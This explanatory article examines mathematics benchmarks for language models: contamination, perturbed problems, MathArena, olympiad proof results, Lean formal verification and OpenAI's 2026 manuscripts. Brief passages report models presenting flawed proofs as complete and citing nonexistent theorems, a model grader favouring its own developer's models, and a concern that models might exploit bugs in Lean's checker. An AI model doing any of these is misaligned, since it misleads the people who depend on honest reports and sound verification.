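A lower score on new problems means little if they are harder, so the team took care over the match. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed its checks. It then discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In a timed test, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, whose training data was older than GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets. (This last check is weak. GPT-NeoX had failed nearly all of GSM8K in HELM, and a model that weak can't reveal a small difference in difficulty.)

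The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. At an accuracy of 70%, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so an 8-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a 2-point drop in a single model could be.

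Memorisation probably explains part of the drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, though the relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36).

However, the ability to solve these problems does not seem to have come from contamination. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone, so they inferred that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if its training data also included the test.

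### New names and numbers

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, then filled each template with new names and numbers in 50 different ways. In one original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls. The toys total 62, so the tube held 14 balls. The template also allows 60 blocks, 45 animals, 50 rings and 250 toys in all, which changes the answer to 95 but not the method of solution.

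They also made some questions longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which changes the answer to $18.

The table gives results for seven of the 25 models. The last column shows results for questions with an added fact that does not affect the answer.

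| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
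| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The standard deviation of scores across the 50 versions of the test was 1.6 to 3.6 points for these seven models. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops and the variation as signs that models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data, and they hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

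The drop in accuracy with extra clauses is weak evidence for that conclusion because each clause makes the problem harder by adding calculations, and errors compound with every step. The accuracy of o1-preview, a reasoning model, hardly changed even with two extra clauses.

### The statistical objections

The variation between versions is also what one would expect from chance. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) treat each answer as a random event with a fixed probability $p$ of being correct. A score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of

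$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

For Gemma 2 9B, with $p$ = 0.791, the formula predicts a spread in scores of 4.1 points. The actual spread was smaller, at 3.0 points.

The drops are also uncertain because each model's score on the original questions comes from only 100 of them. Gemma 2 9B got 87 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%. Its score on the altered questions, 79.1%, is just inside that interval. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, three did significantly worse on the altered questions, one did significantly better and 21 showed no significant difference.

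Two of those four significant results may come from errors in the published table. The table lists the same score on the altered questions for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, 74.6% with a standard deviation of 2.94, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The two versions of Gemma 7B also have the same score on the altered questions. If someone copied these figures from one row to the other, the base Llama model's gain and the base Gemma model's 24-point drop are not real.

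As a group, the models seem to have done somewhat worse on the altered questions. Ivanova and colleagues compared seven models, the largest from each family, and found a drop that was just significant (p = 0.047). For the smallest models from each family, the drop was not significant (p = 0.078).

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their critics had chosen the wrong standard. They argued that a solver that understood a school problem would get every version right, so its score should hardly vary. They accepted that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

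### Larger numbers and arithmetic slips

Some of the altered questions also had harder arithmetic. In the toy problem, the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original problem, where the total is 62 and the answer is 14.

Ivanova and colleagues gave two small models plain addition questions such as 147 + 562. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and for Llama 3 8B it also fell with each carry. The table gives the accuracies that their fitted formula predicts.

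| Sum | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two three-digit numbers, one carry | 99% | 92% |
| Two six-digit numbers, three carries | 85% | 69% |

For the toy problem, they estimated that Phi-3.5 mini would do all three calculations correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from a single template.

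Arithmetic errors explain less of the drop for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its solutions and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. If a problem needs four calculations, that difference lowers the chance of getting them all right by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8 points.

A larger re-analysis from May 2026 supports both sides in part. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) ran 20 of the open models again on the original and altered questions. They confirmed that the altered questions contain larger numbers, then separated the effect of the numbers from the effect of the alteration with a formula of this kind:

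$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_q + bV + cD$$

$P$ is the probability of a correct answer, and $a_q$ is how easy template $q$ is for the model. $V$ is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original. $D$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.5 for the altered one above. If $b$ is clearly negative, the model does worse on altered questions even after allowing for larger numbers.

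Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect without the term for larger numbers, but only four of those eight still did when the term was included. Twenty tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm, so the alterations probably affected some of the models. The other 12 may also have had drops too small to detect with 100 original questions.

The models that did show an effect seem to have had different problems. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program to do the calculation, which suggests that it struggled with arithmetic. Five of the eight showed no significant effect under any of four other prompt formats. Długosz and colleagues suspected that two of these, Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, had relied on patterns learned in training.

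All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o and o1-mini already showed no clear drop in score when names and numbers were changed, according to results that Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024.

### Irrelevant facts

Adding an irrelevant fact had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

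Every model did worse on questions with an irrelevant fact added, and Ivanova and colleagues agreed that all the drops were statistically significant. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. Solved examples of the same question without the irrelevant fact did not help Llama 3 8B, but they helped some weaker models.

Some of the questions are arguably ambiguous. One is about how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donated items should not count. Others are clear, such as one in which Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, with a note that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

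*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant facts, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, they found almost the same drop as in 2024. They then had GPT-5.5 remove every question whose added fact might reasonably affect the answer. On the remaining 117, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

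This result undermines the 2024 finding more than it shows progress since then. The researchers tested the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, and it too had no clear drop on the filtered questions. Much of GPT-4o's apparent weakness may therefore have come from how the questions were worded.

The filter may have been too strict, though. GPT-5.5 rejected a question that mentioned how much the same bags had weighed last season, a detail most people would probably ignore, much as Liam should ignore last year's prices. A model that makes this kind of mistake may also judge such questions to be ambiguous, and removing them would hide the mistake. This is less of a worry because a second, more lenient filter that kept 36% of the questions led to the same conclusion. With only 117 questions, the stricter test could still have missed a drop of a few points.

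### Small edits that require a new method

New numbers leave the method of solution unchanged, so a model could solve the altered problem by repeating a method it had memorised. To test for this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, changed 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. A simple edit keeps the original method, while a hard edit changes only a few words but makes that method fail. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits, and a second person checked each answer. This is one of the original problems beside its hard version:

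| | Original | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. | The same, but the three present in a specific order. |
| Task | Find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. | Find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second, and the second next to the third. |
| Favourable cases | 10 of 120 groups | 20 of 720 ordered choices |
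| Answer | 1/12 | 1/36 |

In the hard version, the second presenter has to sit between the other two. There are 10 seats for that person and 2 ways to arrange the neighbours, which gives the 20 favourable cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the problem as the original one and answered 1/12.

The researchers tested 18 models without tools. These are the results for six of them:

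| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple edits barely affected the three reasoning models. GPT-4o lost 5 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, treating the two sets as separate samples. The drops on the hard edits are too large to be due to chance. For example, o1-mini fell 16 points from the original, with a standard error of about 3.

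One older model, MetaMath 13B, had clearly memorised problems. It solved 32.3% of the original problems that came from MATH's training set, but only 7.3% after a simple edit. On problems from the test set, it scored about the same before and after the edit (5.2% and 7.8%).

For the stronger models, a drop in score on the hard edits could come from memorisation of the original problems or from the added difficulty of the new ones. Huang and colleagues describe the hard version as more difficult, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that its edits make the problems more complex. Some edits raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number too large to try every case. A person who fully understood the original problem might also fail the new version, so the 16-point drop doesn't measure how much of o1-mini's score came from memory.

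The wrong answers are better evidence that models rely on the original problems. The researchers read a sample of errors and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from answering the original problem or using its method. For example, one original problem asked for all the solutions to an equation, while the new version asks only for the smallest, which is 10. o1-mini sometimes gave both 10 and 13, which also satisfies the equation. The percentages are rough because they come from only 20 errors. A 95% interval for the 40% runs from about 22% to 61%.

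In another experiment, the models saw the original problem and its solution before attempting the hard version. This corrected 24–40% of the large closed models' errors, but they also failed problems they had solved without it, and for most models the net gain was under 5 points. Greater difficulty can't explain the new failures, since the problems stayed the same. Some may be ordinary variation between attempts, but others are consistent with the idea that a familiar solution can mislead a model. All 18 models date from early 2025 or before, so these results do not show that current models make the same mistake.

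### MathArena and new contests

Problems from a new contest did not exist when developers trained the models. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new contests within hours or days of each contest. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that each model answers every question four times and receives the average score. A program and a model judge each compare the answers with the reference, and a person reviews any answer on which they disagree. The leaderboard flags every model released after the contest it took.

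The project's first paper covers 130 problems from four final-answer contests held in the first half of 2025: the AIME, the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), and contests run at Brown University (BRUMO) and Carnegie Mellon (CMIMC).

| Model | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 91.3% (±2.4) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.8% | 91.7% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 90.6% (±2.5) |
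| GPT OSS 120B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 85.6% | 89.3% (±2.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 58.1% | 79.5% (±3.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 67.5% | 90.8% | 66.9% | 77.3% (±3.5) |
| Top 1% of contestants | 84.4% | 66.8% | not available | not available | not available |

The intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the four answers to each problem were independent, but a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. Counting each problem only once doubles the interval for GPT-5 to about ±4.9 points. The first three models in the table are too close to rank.

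These high scores may also reflect contamination, because GPT-5 came out after all four contests. Models released before a contest provide clean evidence. On the 2025 HMMT, models from before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored below 10%, and scores rose sharply with o1 and later reasoning models. Since o1 also came out before the contest, its improvement can't be due to training on the problems.

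MathArena also found signs that contamination had raised scores on the 2024 AIME. Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty between the 2024 and 2025 exams. Many models still scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and one early reasoning model, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known. The 2024 AIME scores in many developers' reports, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and o1, may be somewhat too high, but this comparison does not show by how much for any one of them.

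A new contest rules out only some of the ways in which a model can have an unfair advantage:

| Possible advantage | Ruled out if the model is older than the contest? |
|---|---|
| Training on the contest's problems and solutions | Yes |
| Choosing a model's settings by its score on this contest | Yes |
| Having seen similar problems in older contests or on forums | No |
| Long practice on this style of contest | No |

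The researchers found problems online that closely resembled 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME and 1 of the 30 in HMMT. Most of these were among the easier contest problems, and the researchers did not think the overlap had affected the overall results. Human contestants also practice for a particular style of contest, and doing so is not cheating, but it means that a high score may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

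The same models did worse on less familiar problems. MathArena tested six of them on 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming, and let them run code. GPT-5 solved 55% (±10.9), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16%.

### Final-answer results in 2026

By 2026, final-answer contests had become too easy to separate the best models. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* page lists scores for 35 models, the highest being 99.2%. If that model answered 30 problems four times each, it made one mistake in 120 answers. The page does not record who ran the test, and an entry from June could belong to a model that came out after the February exam. On the site's *HMMT Feb 2026* page, the highest of nine scores is 93.9%, which the model's developer reported.

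MathArena has moved to harder material. Its second paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), argues that individual tests are too narrow and become saturated too quickly, and describes new evaluations that include proofs and questions from recent research papers. According to LLM Reference, Claude Opus 5 scored 91.3% on the June 2026 edition of the research questions, which has 49 problems with checkable final answers. With so few problems, the standard error is about 4 points.

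Progress has been fastest on Apex 2025, a much harder set of final-answer problems. The scores below come from Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025* page as of May 2026.

| Model | Apex 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% |

OpenAI's score rose by 67 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The problems date from 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them. The best scores on the new contests and the June research questions, which are also above 90%, are better evidence against contamination.

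### What a score says about reliability

Altered problems are a direct test of unreliability because the versions of a template are about equally hard. Suppose a model solves template $t$ with probability $p_t$ when someone fills it with new names and numbers. If a test uses each of 100 templates once, and the results are independent, the variance of the number of correct answers is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} p_t(1-p_t)$$

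If a model always solved 95 templates and always failed the other 5, every $p_t$ would be 0 or 1, and it would get the same score on all 50 versions of the test. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 1.87, or a variance of 3.5. With an average score of 94.9%, the variance could be at most 4.8, which would happen if every template were equally likely to cause a mistake. Its errors were therefore spread over many templates that it usually solved. Ivanova and colleagues were right that variation of this size is unsurprising, but it still means that GPT-4o was unreliable on school problems in 2024.

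Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini could also find the right method for a problem but did not use it in every attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered round-table problem in half of its attempts, and o1-mini solved the problem with the answer 10 in three quarters of its attempts.

The best models of 2026 make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but a near-perfect score on a short test can't show that they make none. If a model answers all 30 AIME problems correctly once, its failure rate on similar problems could still be almost 10%, since a model that fails that often would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 correct answers in a row on different problems.

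Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that people want to know whether a system can do mathematics, which a test score measures only imperfectly. Combining many tests should help because their separate flaws partly cancel out, but it helps less when the tests share a flaw. GSM8K, GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic all consist of short word problems with one numerical answer, so good results on all three are little evidence about other mathematics.

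A high score on new problems is evidence that the model will solve about the same share of similar problems it has not seen. For some small open models of 2024, GSM8K scores overstate that share by several points. A score doesn't show which problems the model will fail, so anyone who needs a particular answer to be right still has to check it.

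## Results on proofs and research mathematics

Nearly all the tests so far grade only the final answer. Mathematicians usually want a proof, an argument that shows a statement must hold in every case it covers. In early 2025, models that excelled at final-answer contests were very bad at proofs. By late 2026, models had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

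### Why a correct answer is not a proof

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a proof contest for school pupils who qualify through earlier exams, including the AIME. One of its 2025 problems asks for every positive whole number $k$ that makes

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

a whole number for every positive whole number $n$. The symbol in brackets is the number of ways to choose $i$ things from $n$.

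For $n = 2$, the expression is $(1 + 2^k + 1)/3$. Setting $k$ to 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6, so of these only the even values of $k$ give an integer. A few cases with $n = 3$ and $n = 4$ suggest that every even $k$ gives an integer there too. "All even numbers" is the correct answer, and it would get full marks on a test that grades only the final answer.

These calculations come close to proving half of the result. Powers of 2 alternately leave remainders of 2 and 1 when divided by 3, so $2^k + 2$ is a multiple of 3 only if $k$ is even, which rules out every odd $k$. But $k = 6$ might still fail at $n = 1{,}000$, and checking more values of $n$ can never rule out a failure at a larger one. The hard part is to show that no even $k$ fails for any $n$.

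Experts can grade a proof against a marking scheme, which is slow but allows partial credit. A program can instead check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but it rejects any proof with a gap, however small.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven reasoning models on the six USAMO problems, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each problem four times. The four graders had all been on their country's IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for it. They practised grading on three problems from the year before, and two of them independently marked each solution out of 7.

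The USAMO does not publish marking schemes, so the team wrote its own. The first problem fixes two whole numbers, $k$ and $d$. The task is to show that for every large enough odd $n$, all the digits of $n^k$ are greater than $d$ when one writes it in base $2n$. The case $k = 2$ is easy, because

$$n^2 = \frac{n-1}{2} \times 2n + n$$

so the two digits are $(n-1)/2$ and $n$, and both grow with $n$. A full solution has to handle every $k$. The scheme gives 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula in a manageable form, 2 for showing that the digits must be large, and 1 for naming a value of $n$ beyond which the result holds.

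The table shows the average points. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Other four (of 28) | Total (of 42) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
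| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4% |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3% |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2% |

The top four models earned nearly all their points on the two easiest problems. Only one of the 168 solutions from the other seven models got full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 87.5% on that year's AIME in MathArena's tests, so a high score on the qualifying exam was a poor predictor of a model's ability to write proofs.

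Contamination could only have inflated these results. Of the top four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public. The graders also knew more than they should have about some of the models, because the team added five of the eleven, including the top four, after the first round of anonymous marking.

### What went wrong in the proofs

Faulty logic was the most common error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, proved a fact about one coefficient of a polynomial and then applied it to all of them. Models also called crucial steps trivial without justifying them, and generalized from patterns in small cases without proof. Many repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts at a problem.

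The models were weaker at argument than at calculation, which was mostly sound. The original DeepSeek-R1 made more algebra and arithmetic mistakes than the other models, but its May version made no critical ones. On the geometry problem, nine of the 44 solutions were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations instead of geometric insight.

The models also rarely recognised failure. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The exceptions were two attempts by o3 on the second problem. A reader needs far more time to deal with a wrong proof that looks finished than with an admission of failure. In all four of its attempts at the sixth problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find anywhere.

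Petrov and colleagues blamed some of this on reinforcement learning that rewards a boxed final answer. In one attempt at the problem about $k$, QwQ correctly concluded that all even numbers satisfy the condition but boxed only 2. The explanation is plausible, since training that ignores the argument does little to make it rigorous, but one example is weak evidence.

### Models as graders of the same proofs

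The team also had three models mark the solutions, giving each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini gave marks that were far too high. The human graders gave o3-mini's own solutions 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5.

o4-mini came much closer to the human marks but seems to have favoured OpenAI's models. From the published totals, it over-marked the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. The difference might come from style, since OpenAI's models tended to present their solutions more clearly, and a clear layout can make a bad argument look better.

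In early 2025, most of these models could not write an olympiad proof or reliably recognise a flawed one. The failures are connected, because a model that can't detect a gap in a proof can't repair it or choose the best of several drafts.

### Olympiad gold in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026

The IMO took place four months later. It also has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants write proofs that can run to several pages (Scientific American). Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That is 83%, compared with 30% for the best model on the USAMO.

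The difference is unlikely to be due to easier problems. Petrov and colleagues considered USAMO problems comparable in difficulty to those on the IMO's shortlist. Grok 4, which is newer than the Grok 3 they tested, scored only 11.9% (5 of 42 points) on the 2025 IMO, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Google and OpenAI had entered stronger systems than those available to the public.

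Some of the improvement came from longer thinking. Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI statement that o1 thought for seconds and the olympiad model for hours. Google DeepMind also gave its system more time, along with good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on solving IMO problems. It had trained the system with reinforcement learning on more theorem-proving data.

Petrov and colleagues had suggested that existing reinforcement learning methods might not be enough for tasks that need detailed logical precision. Google DeepMind also used reinforcement learning, but on material much closer to the task, and this training makes those doubts look too pessimistic.

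More computation alone did not produce high scores. In the USAMO study, o1-pro averaged 1.2 points at a cost of $228 for 24 attempts, while the May version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 points at a cost of $0.91 for the same number of attempts.

Scores also depend on how solutions are selected. The USAMO scores are averages of four attempts, while an olympiad entry is a single paper that may be the best of many drafts. Comparing the two contests therefore can't show how much a typical attempt improved between March and July.

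InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, achieved the first perfect scores by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026. Huawei used a system called Celia, and RedNote used a model called dots-note-3.0. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. RedNote said the rules banned human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the work. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

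Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. All four scored 42 out of 42.

The weakness of March 2025 on problems of this kind had disappeared within sixteen months. One perfect paper is weak evidence of reliability because it has only six problems. The six perfect papers together are much stronger evidence, though they all cover the same problems.

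### Tests closer to research

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented pupil can find in a few hours. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of harder problems that challenge even specialists. The best models of the time solved almost none of them. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private to prevent contamination, but Petrov and colleagues note that this also makes progress harder for outsiders to follow. FrontierMath scores are based on final answers, so they do not show that a model can prove its results.

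Keeping a test private doesn't prevent a developer with access from training on it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI did not disclose this at the launch. Access does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but critics reasonably objected, because a high score by an OpenAI model is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the same score by a model whose developer never had the problems.

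First Proof, from February 2026, requires complete arguments. Leading specialists contributed ten problems from their own research, and at least two had been open for years before the contributors solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Few specialists can do such reviews, and models can write proofs much faster than people can read them.

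### How a program checks a proof

A formal proof avoids most of this reading. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Checking so many steps by hand is impractical, so mathematicians use software. They have formalised the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, among others.

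The best-known software for this is Lean, a programming language for writing both a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. If a model skips a step as "trivial", the check fails.

Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is to make $a$, $b$ and $c$ natural numbers. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the resulting statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

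There are therefore four things to check when a model's proof comes with Lean code:

1. The formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one.
4. The proof is valid according to independent checking programs as well as Lean's own.

Even the first check can be a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked all of them. (The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem from them.)

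Formal proofs can also be difficult to compile. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and an outside mathematician could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The fourth check became more important in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the required statement. Breitner had not seen a model try this unless asked to. The Lean community responded with more independent checkers (36 by December) and with checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness.

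### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its first result of the year on an open problem, a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in the summer and described ten more results on long-standing open problems. The company put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

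OpenAI gave that number for a much larger release on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results each came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service.

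The rate is

$$\frac{372}{4{,}000} = 9.3\%$$

The 9% rate is not equivalent to a test score, because people who write test questions know that each one has an answer and roughly how hard it is. These were open problems, and some may be far beyond any known method. OpenAI also chose the problems, and a list with more obscure questions or fewer famous ones would have given a different rate.

The numerator is also uncertain, because it counts progress together with complete solutions. The model attempted most problems only once and might solve more of them with further attempts. Counting the failures, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for each problem on which the model made progress, if every problem took as much computation as the average success.

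A model that scores 9% on such problems can therefore still be very good at mathematics, whereas a similar score on GSM8K in 2022 indicated severe weakness.

### The errors and the Lean code

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The three are 0.4% of the release, but that figure covers only the first day and is not an estimate of how many manuscripts contain mistakes.

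None of the three came with Lean code, which would probably have exposed the error, though about 45% of the manuscripts did. That share overstates how much of the collection a computer has checked, since the code sometimes covers only part of a paper. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

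One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. Its Lean code proves a corollary, which is impressive but weaker than the conjecture. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically carried out all four checks on the collection, though Xena had no reason to expect any to fail.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The best-known result in the October release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems for which the best answer is hard to find, so people settle for a good one.

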